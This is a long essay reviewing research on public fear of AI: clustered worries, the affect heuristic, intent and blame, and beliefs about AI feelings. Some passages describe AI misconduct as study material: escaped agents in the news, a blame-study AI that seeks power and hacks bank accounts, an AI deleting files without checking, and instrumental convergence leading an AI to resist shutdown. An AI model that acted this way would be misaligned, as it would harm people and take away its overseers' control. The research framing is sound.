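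Worry is growing in Britain too, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which followed a week of warnings about the risks. Those warnings may have caused the British worry, but they can't explain the earlier rise in America. One possible cause of that rise is job losses. Reuters noted in June that its poll on household jobs followed a wave of AI-related job cuts at major companies. Another is data centres, which were becoming a local grievance. By October, 66% of Americans opposed building new ones. More direct experience of AI seems a less likely cause, since 21% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI affected their daily lives a lot in both April 2025 and March 2026.

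The warnings may have had an effect even though Quinnipiac's result stayed flat from March to September. Its question was about daily life, and someone who has just started to fear extinction may still expect AI to be useful at work. To detect a new fear of AI acting on its own, pollsters would need to have asked about it before the summer and repeated the question word for word in the autumn.

Even that wouldn't identify the cause, because the escaped agents, the resignation and Amodei's appeal came close together, during an election campaign in which data centres were an issue. Comparing people who did and didn't follow the news wouldn't identify it either, because people already worried about AI are more likely to read about it.

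## Are these separate fears or one general unease about AI?

People who worry about one danger of AI usually worry about the others too. In August 2024, Pew Research Center asked American adults how concerned they were about six possible problems: biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and job loss. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) analysed answers from 5,255 people and found that all 15 pairs of worries were related. The paper put 29% of adults in a group whose members were mostly "extremely concerned" about each problem.

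People may have several separate fears about AI that tend to occur together, perhaps because someone who reads a lot about AI learns about both scams and runaway systems. Or they may have one general attitude to AI that affects every answer, so that someone who dislikes AI says they are "very concerned" about each danger the pollster lists.

The second explanation draws on what Finucane, Slovic and colleagues (2000) called the affect heuristic. People often judge a technology's risk by their overall feeling about it instead of thinking through the particular hazard. In one experiment, people under time pressure were more inclined to rate risky things as useless and useful things as safe. In another, people who read that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits often came to see it as less risky, although they learned nothing new about its risks.

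If people have separate fears about AI, their ratings of its dangers should form groups. People who fear AI-assisted terrorism more than most should also fear AI-assisted hacking more than most, but not necessarily job loss. These groups should remain after researchers subtract each person's general level of worry. Different average ratings aren't enough to show separate fears, because someone whose answers all come from a dislike of AI could still rate extinction as worse than an unfair loan decision.

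The evidence fits a mixture of the two explanations. People differ a lot in how much they worry about AI overall. There are also some signs of narrower groups of fears, but these only partly match the experts' categories.

### Which fears form groups

For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues surveyed 400 US registered voters and 120 AI experts in October 2023. The voters came from an online panel. The experts had published at leading machine learning conferences and were the only ones who took part out of 8,000 invited. Everyone rated 18 scenarios, which the researchers had sorted into seven classes.

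| Class | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Economic | Monopolies; disrupted labour markets; global financial meltdown |
| Ethical | Discrimination; loss of privacy; extreme income inequality |
| Misuse | Terrorist attack with a biological or chemical weapon; terrorist attack with autonomous AI weapons; major cyberattacks |
| Accident | Society can no longer tell what is true; a safety system fails and many people die |
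| Geopolitical | War between the US and China; a shift of power towards authoritarian states; information warfare |
| Environmental | Energy use that destabilizes the climate |
| Existential | Oppressive rule by AI; collapse of civilization; human extinction |

Respondents saw the scenarios one at a time in random order. They used one slider to estimate the chance of each within "a decade or two" and another to rate its impact from negligible to catastrophic. Both voters and experts thought the existential scenarios were less likely than the others but would be worse if they happened. Voters gave higher ratings than experts for both likelihood and impact, and this gap was larger for misuse than for other risks, by 0.595 for impact (standard error 0.11) and 0.319 for likelihood (standard error 0.145) on the model's scale. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't take a side on whether the voters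 were too alarmed or the experts too relaxed.

The impact ratings of both voters and experts formed four clusters at the researchers' correlation cut-off of 0.5: misuse, catastrophe, information and geopolitics. Among voters, for example, ratings for a terrorist attack with a biological or chemical weapon correlated at 0.71 with ratings for autonomous weapons and at 0.60 with ratings for cyberattacks. Both groups' likelihood ratings also formed the misuse, catastrophe and information clusters, but not the geopolitics cluster.

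This is some evidence that misuse is a category for the public as well as for experts. Accidents didn't form a cluster, but with only two scenarios they could hardly have done so. One of these, in which people trust AI so blindly that society loses track of the truth, seems to have joined information warfare in the information cluster. Although information warfare is a deliberate attack rather than an accident, both leave people unable to tell what is true. People may therefore have grouped them by consequence, as many respondents did when they described AI dangers in their own words. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention economic and accident risks together only because both received middling ratings.

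We also cannot tell whether loss of control is a separate fear. The catastrophe cluster includes rule by AI, a collapse that might follow if people lost control of an automated food supply, and extinction from an unspecified cause. These scenarios may cluster because people fear uncontrollable machines, or because all three are enormous disasters.

Voters also linked some dangers that experts kept apart. Those who thought misuse likely also tended to expect geopolitical trouble and a financial meltdown, and those who expected either of these tended to expect catastrophe. In the impact ratings, voters linked cyberattacks and the loss of reliable information to economic damage. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that voters connect misuse to political and economic risks, and those in turn to catastrophe. That would be sensible, since a cyberattack could crash a bank and a terrorist attack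 could start a war. But a general unease about AI would produce the same links, even in someone who had never thought about how one disaster leads to another.

The cut-off may also exaggerate the difference between voters and experts, because a correlation of 0.51 counts as a link and one of 0.49 doesn't. By chance, a true correlation of 0.5 could come out from about 0.42 to 0.57 with 400 voters, and from about 0.35 to 0.62 with 120 experts. Some of the links that only voters made may have been near the cut-off.

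The survey asked who should manage the risks of advanced AI. More than half of voters and more than half of experts chose international treaties, intergovernmental organizations and non-governmental organizations, which the survey offered as a single option. About 26% of voters and 15% of experts chose the companies that develop AI, and voters were less willing than experts to rely on national governments. The survey also asked whether to accelerate AI progress, maintain its rate, slow it down or pause it indefinitely. Voters were much more likely than experts to want it slowed or paused. The analysis didn't compare voters who had different fears, so it doesn't show whether people who fear misuse want different policies from people who fear extinction.

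### How risk and benefit turn into one judgement

If a general feeling about AI shapes people's answers, it should affect what they think of AI's benefits as well as its dangers. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 people in Germany about both. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, judging how likely each development was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how positive or negative overall. The researchers converted the average ratings to a scale from −100 to +100, and some of them are shown here.

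| In ten years | Likelihood | Risk | Usefulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse AI | 68 | 68 | −27 | −66 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | 18 | 57 | −24 | −46 |
| AI destroys humanity | −20 | 42 | −29 | −43 |
| AI considers humans a threat | −12 | 39 | −30 | −43 |
| AI destroys many jobs | 46 | 49 | −14 | −34 |
| AI decides who gets an important loan | 36 | 42 | −13 | −33 |
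| AI carries out medical diagnoses | 47 | 21 | 32 | 16 |

Criminal misuse got the highest risk rating and the worst overall rating of all 71 statements. This agrees with the result when Americans had to choose between human misuse and autonomous AI.

Risk and usefulness ratings together account for about 96% of the variation in the overall ratings of the 71 statements, while likelihood had no significant relation to them. The estimated overall rating is about two thirds of the usefulness rating (0.67) minus about half of the risk rating (0.49). For an AI that humans can no longer control, risk lowers the estimate by 28 and the negative usefulness rating lowers it by another 16, which gives −44. The actual rating was −46.

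The same calculation gives −52 for criminal misuse, but the actual figure is −66. People apparently dislike criminal misuse more than its risk and lack of usefulness explain, perhaps because they object to the crime itself. One general attitude to AI wouldn't predict this extra dislike.

The 96% figure describes averages, in which differences between individuals largely cancel out. To compare individuals, Brauner and colleagues averaged each person's ratings over the 15 statements. People who saw more risk in AI generally saw less benefit (a correlation of −0.64), as the affect heuristic predicts. A technology can be both useful and dangerous, as many medicines are, so this correlation isn't a logical necessity.

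The link was weaker among experts. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, gave the same statements to 119 AI researchers, mostly in Germany and the Netherlands, and found a correlation of −0.30. Usefulness influenced the experts' overall judgement about three times as much as risk did, compared with about twice as much for the public. Experts may rely less on a general feeling because they know more about particular uses of AI. But many of them were contacts of the research team or were invited by those contacts, so they may not be typical of AI researchers.

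The experts also spread their ratings more widely, which Brauner and colleagues take as a sign of more nuanced views. Part of this is probably chance, because only about 25 experts rated each statement, compared with about 230 members of the public, and averages of small groups vary more. But chance is unlikely to explain the largest gaps. The experts rated the likelihood of AI destroying humanity at −76, compared with the public's −20.

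Some of the public's ratings look like quick impressions. People rated an AI that destroys humanity as about as risky as one that decides on loans. They also rated the AI that destroys humanity as no more useless than one that creates valuable works of art, which scored −38 for usefulness. The risk ratings could make sense if people thought extinction was unlikely, but the usefulness ratings are hard to justify.

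The researchers also asked how harmful each development would be to society, but dropped this question because the answers were almost the same as those for personal risk (a correlation of 0.93). However, in American polls, people often distinguish between harm to society and harm to themselves. Rapid ratings on similar scales may hide distinctions that people make when they have a reason to.

The German survey wasn't designed to find groups of fears. Each person saw only 15 statements, so about 46 people would have rated both criminal misuse and loss of control, too few to measure well how the two ratings correlate. Brauner and colleagues averaged each person's ratings, treating them as signs of one general attitude without testing whether there was one.

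It matters what causes the link between risk and benefit. In Dolan (2025), *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, Brauner suggests that developers and policymakers who want more acceptance of AI may achieve more by highlighting its benefits than by reducing its risks. He calls this finding controversial. The regression behind it can't establish that this would work. If it did work through the affect heuristic, people would perceive less risk even though the actual risk hadn't changed. Participants seemed to care about safeguards. When asked for the most important aim of AI governance, 45% chose human control and supervision, far ahead of transparency (13%) and data protection (12%).

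### What attitude questionnaires find

Psychologists have also used factor analysis to look for separate fears. In *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020) surveyed 891 German internet users in autumn 2019. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how threatening they found AI that recognizes things, predicts outcomes, recommends actions or makes decisions. Each person answered about one randomly assigned setting, which was loans, job applications or medical treatment. AI that makes decisions scored 4 or more in all three settings, while AI that detects diseases scored 1.8.

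Kieslich and colleagues then tested whether people saw the four functions as distinct. To pass, the three questions about a function had to have more in common with each other than that function had with any other. All four functions passed in all three settings. However, the questions about each function were near-synonyms, such as those asking people to rate AI that would "recommend", "propose" and "suggest" a treatment. Almost anyone would answer these alike, which makes the functions look more distinct.

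The study also measured how afraid people felt. The four perceived threats overlapped so much that a model in which each had the same effect on fear fitted the data about as well as one in which the effects differed. So people distinguished between the functions, but there was no clear sign that any had its own connection to fear. The scale covers what an AI system does, not how it causes harm, so it can't show whether people distinguish misuse from accidents.

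Other questionnaires put several kinds of danger together:

- The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale has a positive and a negative factor. According to *Tool, Threat, Tutor, Talk, and Trend*, a study of students' attitudes to ChatGPT, the negative one combines worry, lack of control, perceived evil and mistrust. Loss of control and malice are therefore part of the same factor.
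- In *The darker side of positive AI attitudes*, a study of social media use, one fear score combines fear of AI with the beliefs that it will destroy humankind and that it will cause many job losses.
- An AI anxiety scale described by Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Born to Fear the Machine?*, has four dimensions. Three cover job replacement, humanlike robots and learning to use AI. The fourth, "sociotechnical blindness", covers malfunctions, misuse, unforeseen problems and AI that escapes human oversight.

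The anxiety scale comes closest to comparing the experts' categories. It separates job loss, a structural harm, from the rest, but groups accidents, misuse and loss of control into one fear. This seems to conflict with the American survey of 18 scenarios, where misuse and catastrophe formed separate clusters. The difference may come from the questions, since a questionnaire with only one question about misuse can't produce a separate misuse factor.

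Tan and colleagues gave this scale and others to 162 pairs of Chinese twins. They found that sociotechnical blindness shared genetic influences with a moral preference for authority, while personal fear of robots shared them with a sensitivity to being treated unfairly. These different links suggest that the fears don't all come from one attitude, although 162 pairs is a small sample for this kind of analysis.

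Researchers often use a statistic called Cronbach's alpha to justify combining fears into one score. It measures how consistently people answer a set of questions, and normally lies between 0 and 1. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) combined eight concerns, including phone scams, a threatened job and a robot that recommends cancer treatment, and reported an alpha of 0.87. Alpha rises with the number of questions, so a high value doesn't show that the concerns are a single fear. With eight questions, 0.87 requires an average correlation between questions of only about 0.46. Two separate groups of four fears, with correlations of 0.7 within each group and 0.27 between them, would give the same alpha.

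### How the format can make fears look alike

Part of the correlation between fears may come from the way people fill in surveys. Suppose half of all people worry one point more than the rest about scams, and half worry one point more about runaway AI, but the two worries are unrelated. Suppose also that half of people mark every answer one point higher than the others do. The two sets of ratings would then have a correlation of 0.5. This is the cut-off that Gruetzemacher and colleagues used for their clusters, so a habit of this size could produce a borderline link by itself. It would not explain as well why some pairs of scenarios have much higher correlations than others.

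*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports a common check for this problem, which looks for a single factor behind all the main measures, including trust in AI, perceived risk and support for policies. The factor accounted for 37% of the variation, below the usual warning level of 50%. The paper acknowledges that the test isn't definitive. An answering habit that accounted for a third of the variation in every answer would stay below the warning level, but would still create a correlation of about 0.33 between unrelated fears.

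The Pew data show signs of the same problem. Rafe and colleagues sorted people into four groups using a method that assumes answers to different questions are unrelated within each group. That assumption failed for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions. The links that remained within groups were concentrated among the six questions about worries, which had the same five answer choices, and among three general questions about AI. Rafe and colleagues attribute the links between the worries to the shared answer choices, but the content of the worries may also have contributed.

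Rafe and colleagues found four groups of adults, which are roughly the groups one would expect if people differed mainly in their general level of worry. One group mostly chose "somewhat concerned" for all six worries, another "very concerned" and a third "extremely concerned". The fourth, about 11% of adults, was less worried and gave more varied answers. Rafe and colleagues argue that the groups differ in kind, and not just in how worried they are, but these results suggest otherwise.

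That worry may not be specific to AI. The more alarmed groups also saw speeding, drunk driving and phone use at the wheel as bigger problems in their communities than other groups did. These differences were small, but a dislike of AI can't explain them. They could come from a tendency to worry about everything or a habit of choosing the strongest answer.

People who are extremely concerned about AI don't seem to rate it badly on everything, which doesn't fit a general attitude to AI. When asked whether AI or humans drive better, they were about as favourable to AI as the least worried group. The "somewhat concerned" group favoured human drivers most. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to distrust of AI, but by their own figures only 46% of that group distrusted AI with important decisions, compared with 68% and 79% of the two more worried groups.

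### How to separate the two explanations

A better survey would ask several questions about each kind of danger, with different wording and answer formats. It would also ask about the benefits of AI. Questions about unrelated hazards, such as floods, would help to identify people who worry about hazards in general. Researchers could then use a bifactor model, which divides each answer into a part shared with all the questions about AI, a part shared only with questions about the same kind of danger, and a remainder. If people who fear AI scams more than their general attitude toward AI predicts also fear AI-assisted terrorism more than predicted, misuse is a separate fear.

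An experiment would be more convincing, because it could change one fear and measure the effect on others. Researchers could show a random half of the participants a credible report that engineers have found a reliable way to switch off any AI system. If the fears are separate, readers should worry less about loss of control but about as much as before about scams. If a general attitude is behind both fears, both should fall. Another group could read only about a medical benefit of AI. If that reduced their fear of scams, the affect heuristic would be the most likely reason. Hoes and Gilardi's finding that one worry about AI does not displace another can't settle the question, since neither explanation requires fears to compete.

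## Does it matter to people whether the harm was meant?

In the German survey by Brauner and colleagues, people disliked criminal misuse of AI more than its risk and lack of usefulness could explain. One likely reason is that criminals mean to do harm.

People could use a simple rule to sort the dangers of AI: whether the harm is intended. Misuse and malice would go in one group and accidents in the other. Loss of control could go in either, depending on whether someone pictures an AI that hates people or one that merely pursues the wrong goal.

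It can be sensible to fear intended harm more than unintended harm, because someone who means harm may find a way around precautions. A burglar who finds the door locked may try a window. But psychologists have found that intention also changes how people judge damage that has already happened, when there is nothing left to predict.

### Intended harm seems larger

People blame someone much more for harm that was intended. In a study called *Moral contamination*, participants judged someone who knocked a child to the ground and broke the child's arm. Their average blame rating was 6.6 if the person did it on purpose and 0.9 if not. More surprisingly, intention also affects how bad the damage itself seems.

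Ames and Fiske (2013) tested whether people judge the same harm to be worse when it is intended, in a series of studies titled *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*. In one, 80 people read about a chief executive whose bad investment cost his employees part of their pay, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*. Some read that he had made a mistake, and others that he had done it deliberately so that the employees would work harder for future profits. The loss was the same in both versions, but people thought the deliberate cut did more damage to the employees and their families, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*.

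In another experiment, participants read about a town that had run short of water. Losses then flashed up one at a time, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for crops, and participants estimated the total. The true total was $2,862. People who read that there was too little rain estimated $2,753 on average, while those who read that a man had diverted the river estimated $5,120, according to the blog post *Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013). Paying people to be accurate didn't remove the overestimate. Neither did asking them separately about punitive damages, which gave them another way to express their anger.

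The water experiment has the more striking numbers but the weaker design, because its two versions differ in more than intention. A person caused the shortage in one, and nature caused it in the other. *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014) reports four experiments in which people judged the same damage, such as the number of birds killed by an oil spill, more negatively when humans had caused it than when nature had. Since oil spills are rarely deliberate, human causation seems to matter even without intention, and it may explain part of the gap of almost $2,400 between the two groups' estimates.

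The pay experiment avoids this problem, since the same man causes the same loss in both versions. It is also closer to what many experts fear from AI, because the chief executive hurt his employees to raise profits, without wishing them harm. Ames and Fiske didn't test whether their findings extend to AI, but if people find what he did worse than a mistake, they may also find it worse when an AI knowingly harms people to reach some other goal, even if they don't think it hates them.

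In the studies that measured people's wish to blame the culprit, that wish statistically accounted for the whole effect. The researchers think people exaggerate the damage to justify blaming him. But their later paper, *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, points out that researchers usually infer this wish from other answers, such as how blameworthy the culprit seems. Someone who honestly believes the damage was greater would also blame him more, so the belief could be causing the blame.

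If the effect extends to AI, people will overestimate the cost of AI scams relative to equally expensive AI errors. Ames and Fiske worry that governments already spend too much on harms that feel intentional, such as terrorism, at the expense of problems such as malnutrition. Structural harm from AI could also get too little funding, because there is no culprit to blame.

### Terrorist attacks and accidents

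In *Predicting and modelling public response to a terrorist strike*, Burns and Slovic compared reactions to attacks and accidents more directly. They asked students in San Diego County to imagine an incident at a local theme park. The 16 scenarios differed in whether terrorists were responsible, whether the harm came from an explosion or an infectious disease, and the number of casualties (0, 15 or 495), among other things. Terrorism and the type of harm had the most influence on the students' reactions. The number of casualties made little difference once the analysis allowed for the other features.

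Terrorism suggests an organized enemy who may strike again as well as an intent to harm, so its influence does not prove that intention matters more than the size of a disaster. Some of the scenarios without terrorists described deliberate crimes, and others described harm that nobody intended. This difference was classed as motive, which had less influence than either terrorism or negligence.

Burns and Slovic (2008), in *The Diffusion of Fear*, then used the survey in a computer simulation of a city of one million adults, in which an incident at the park kills 500 people. Two months later, 44% of adults were still fearful after an anthrax attack, 24% after a bomb and 20% after an accidental propane explosion. The bomb caused much more fear than the accident at first, but after two months the difference was only four points, compared with 20 points between the two deliberate attacks.

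Burns and Slovic attribute most of the difference between the attacks to the length of the investigation, which they set, partly by their own judgment, at 60 days for anthrax, 30 for the bomb and 10 for the accident. Their assumption about how soon the community would step in to reassure people mattered even more. Two months after the simulated anthrax attack, 20% of people were fearful if the community stepped in after one day, and 62% if it took five days. The simulation therefore shows what would follow from plausible assumptions, and adds little independent evidence that people fear intended harm more. If Burns and Slovic are right about investigations, an AI failure that engineers can't explain for months might frighten people for longer than an attack whose culprit the police catch at once.

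### Do people think an AI can mean harm?

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) describes a fully guilty mind as one that wants to cause harm and knows that its action will do so. Stuart and Kneer argue that, on some definitions of knowledge, an AI can have that knowledge. It is harder to accept that an AI can have the desire, especially for people who think that wanting something requires feelings.

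Few people think that today's systems have feelings. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as perceiving things and having feelings, such as pleasure or pain, from a viewpoint of one's own. The median adult put the chance that some AI system already had it at 5%, rising to 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100. The researchers' medians were 1%, 25% and 70%.

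Other studies mostly agree. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) reports that people credit AI with slightly more sentience than a stone, and that an AI's claim to be sentient has a limited effect on what they believe. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a study in which most Americans allowed for some possibility that language models are conscious, but that majority would include anyone who put the chance at just 5%. In the latest study, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 66% of 199 Americans gave the AI systems they use the lowest possible score for both the capacity to feel pleasure and the capacity to feel pain.

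Many people think feelings would make an AI more dangerous. In the 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and 14% disagreed. Among the AI researchers surveyed, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed.

This could mean that people expect a machine with feelings to resent its makers, or that they expect it to be more capable. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book, while no such task had a majority among the researchers. Someone who thinks this way would consider a machine with feelings more dangerous even if it were good-natured. The survey didn't ask people for their reasons, and neither group reached a consensus on whether such systems would treat humanity more morally. The 59% were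 also making a comparison, so their answer doesn't show that they think an AI without feelings is safe.

An older result is similarly ambiguous. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organization, 70% of Americans supported a global ban on developing sentience in robots and AI. Some supporters may fear what a sentient machine would do, but others may want to protect the machine. In the same survey, 68% agreed that people must not cause unnecessary suffering to language models that develop the capacity to suffer.

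### Whom people blame

People can hold a machine responsible without first deciding whether it has feelings. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) comes closest to comparing misuse with an AI that acts on its own. In each of its five experiments, which used British and American participants, someone or something hacks into bank accounts and the owners lose money, but who decides to do it varies. Participants rated each party's blame separately, from 0 to 100. The second experiment had three versions, each given to just over 50 people.

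| What happens | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user orders the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decides to seek power, and chooses hacking to pay for it | 49 | 73 |

The AI carries out the hacking in all three versions, so participants must have cared who decided to do it. This is good evidence that people distinguish misuse of an AI from an AI acting on its own, even when the damage is identical and nobody has given them the categories.

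Participants blamed the AI about equally whether it was carrying out a harmless request or seeking power for itself, although many people would probably find the power-seeking version more sinister. But participants weren't told in either version that the AI wanted to hurt anyone. The groups were also so small that the experiment could have missed a difference of several points.

Carro and Lagnado conclude that people look for whoever acted knowingly, purposefully and without outside constraint. That is a weaker kind of intention than a wish to do harm, and a machine could have it without feeling anything. In the first experiment, which used only the harmless request, 26% of participants' explanations mentioned intent or foresight and 20% mentioned autonomy. But the main questions covered cause, blame, foresight and what would have happened otherwise, not whether the AI meant harm.

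People blamed humans more when the roles were reversed. A person who chose hacking after an AI had asked for money got a blame rating of 94, about 20 points higher than that of an AI that made the same choice. Carro and Lagnado suggest this is because people see humans as more autonomous. Stuart and Kneer earlier found that people blamed a robot less than a person or a company for the same decision, but several studies of self-driving cars have found that people blame the machine more than the human.

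In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the scenario. In one version, the company knew from its own tests that the system could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants rated the company's blame at 78 on average, even though a malicious user had ordered the attack. When the scenario included a developer, participants blamed the user less, particularly if the user had made a harmless request, but they blamed the AI about as much as before. So people who blame a machine don't necessarily excuse the company that built it.

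How the AI was described also affected blame. When Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that plans and a tool that acts, blame for the user who had made the harmless request fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had done nothing differently.

Nguyen and colleagues studied harm that nobody intended. Their participants acted as jurors and divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. Each judged two of four cases, which included a leaked manuscript, lost business files and a weight-loss plan. In at least one case, 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault. One assigned 65% of the fault to a system that had deleted files "without checking with anyone first". This complaint is about carelessness, which doesn't require ill will, but the researchers had trained participants to look for lack of care, as well as causation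 and foreseeable harm.

How much fault people assigned to the AI was only weakly related to how much of a mind they thought AI has. The correlation was 0.12 for the ability to plan and control itself, and 0.11 for the ability to feel. But Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Joo in which people who perceived more of a mind in an AI blamed it more. The difference may arise because Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems participants use in daily life, and participants may have imagined the system in the story differently. Two thirds of participants also gave AI the lowest possible score for feelings, which left little variation in those scores to correlate with fault.

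Participants then learned that the law doesn't recognize an AI as a person who can be at fault, and divided the fault again without the AI. In 71 of the 97 cases in which someone had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the user or the victim instead of the company. One participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The second time, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user.

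The figure of 71 is somewhat misleading, because scaling up the remaining three shares to reach 100% makes each of them grow. By a stricter measure that corrects for this, fault shifted away from the company in 26 of 95 cases. In a real trial, such a shift would reduce what some victims receive.

### Would people stop worrying about a machine without feelings?

Whether people think an AI has feelings may affect how much they fear it more than how much they blame it. Suppose a woman worries about losing control of AI only because she imagines that it will come to hate people. If she then learns that the machine has no feelings, she may dismiss the whole danger, including the versions that experts warn about.

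Those versions don't require an AI that hates people. According to an idea called instrumental convergence, systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to gather resources and keep themselves running, because both help with almost any goal. A system whose only goal was to finish a task could therefore try to stop its operators from switching it off.

Some people think AI isn't dangerous because it has no feelings. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence warning that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* asked 1,101 Americans for their opinion of the warning that year and coded the reasons of the 342 who disagreed. About 5% of those who disagreed (17 people) said that AI wasn't capable of such harm, typically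 because it wasn't sentient or had no emotions. One thought it had no reason to take over because AIs "don't experience actual emotion". Another person, whose answer the researchers coded under a different theme, didn't understand "why AI would want us to be extinct".

Another 8.8%, or about 30 people, said that AI would stay under human control. "It will only do as programed", one wrote, and another asked why a dangerous computer "cannot just be shut off". Information about a machine's feelings wouldn't weaken or strengthen this argument much, because someone who believes people can shut the machine off can dismiss a hateful one as easily as an indifferent one.

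Both objections were rare. The 17 people were about 1.5% of all participants, and some of them argued that AI lacked intelligence or autonomy, not feelings. Far more of those who disagreed (36%) thought that other problems deserved priority. Rethink Priorities also warns that people may give reasons they thought of only after forming an opinion, and it didn't weight the sample to match the population. However, the coding would miss anyone who assumes that danger requires feelings but didn't write it down. It also left out everyone who agreed with the warning, and those are the people who might become less afraid.

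Some AI experts make similar assumptions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 41% of those less familiar with "scalable oversight" (research on how to supervise AI whose work people can't easily check) agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew the concept. Experts who knew about instrumental convergence were also less likely to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own (29%, compared with 41%). Learning these ideas may have changed their minds, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to read about them.

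The strongest evidence against the inference is that Americans doubt that AI has feelings but still worry about AI. In September 2026, 73% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were concerned about a threat to human survival, and CBS News found that most people worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. If fear of AI depended on believing that today's machines have feelings, it should be much less common. But some people may fear future machines that they expect to have feelings, and some of the 73% may have been thinking of people misusing AI.

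None of these studies measured whether people who picture loss of control as AI acting out of malice become less worried when they learn that AI has no feelings. Rethink Priorities recommended experiments on correcting misconceptions about AI, but didn't run any.

To test the inference, researchers could first ask people why an AI might turn against humans, and note who mentions hatred or revenge. Some weeks later, a random third would read that AI has no feelings. Another third would read the same text plus an explanation of how a machine could resist shutdown just to finish its task, and the rest would read about something unrelated. If the inference is right, worry about loss of control should fall in the first group, mainly among people who had mentioned hatred or revenge, and fall less in the second. Worry might instead rise in the first group, because some people may be more afraid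 of a machine that can't feel pity.

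## How does fear of AI compare with fear of earlier technologies?

How frightening a danger seems depends on more than whether anyone means harm. In the 1970s, cars killed tens of thousands of Americans every year and nuclear power plants killed almost nobody, yet many people considered nuclear power the greater risk. Psychologists found that people judged a hazard by whether it could kill many people at once, whether they could protect themselves, and whether anyone understood it, as well as by how many deaths they thought it caused. This work produced a method, the psychometric paradigm, that can be used to compare AI with the technologies that frightened earlier generations.

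### How psychologists map fears

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked 76 people in Oregon to judge 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, and their husbands. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study online in 2013 with 75 Americans, using almost the same tasks.

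Some participants judged the benefits of each item and others judged the risk of dying from it. They gave the lowest item on their list a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so something twice as risky got 20. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable, and if not, how many times safer the activity would have to be. Finally, they rated all 30 items from 1 to 7 on nine qualities:

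- Do people take the risk voluntarily?
- Does death come at once or later?
- Do the people exposed understand the risk?
- Does science understand it?
- Can people avoid harm through skill or care?
- Is the risk new or old?
- Does it kill people one at a time or in large numbers?
- Can people think about it calmly, or do they feel dread?
- If something goes wrong, how likely is it to be fatal?

Researchers average everyone's ratings into a table with a row for each hazard and a column for each quality. Here is a small part of the 2013 table, with some scales reversed so that a higher number always means more of the quality named.

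| | Kills many at once | Gut dread | Beyond personal control | New | Delayed effects | Unknown to those exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 6.0 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Commercial aviation | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Motor vehicles | 4.1 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| X-rays | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 3.9 |

Across all 30 hazards, gut dread correlated with lack of control (0.70) and with the potential to kill many people at once (0.68). Newness correlated with being unknown to those exposed (0.86). Factor analysis reduced the nine columns to two factors, which accounted for 84% of the variation.

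Researchers interpret a factor by its loadings, which here are its correlations with each quality. One factor, which psychologists call dread, had loadings of 0.90 for gut dread, 0.88 for lack of control and 0.85 for killing many at once. The other, which they call unknown risk, had loadings of 0.98 for being unknown to those exposed, 0.88 for newness and 0.83 for delayed effects. Each hazard gets a score on both factors, so researchers can plot it on a map with dread on one axis and unknown risk on the other.

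The best-known map of perceived risk, in Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987), covers 81 hazards and 18 qualities. Reactor accidents and radioactive waste scored high on both of its dimensions, dread and unknown risk. DNA technology, then new, was near the top for unknown risk but aroused much less dread than reactors. Diagnostic X-rays also aroused much less dread than reactors, though both expose people to radiation. Car accidents were familiar and close to average for dread.

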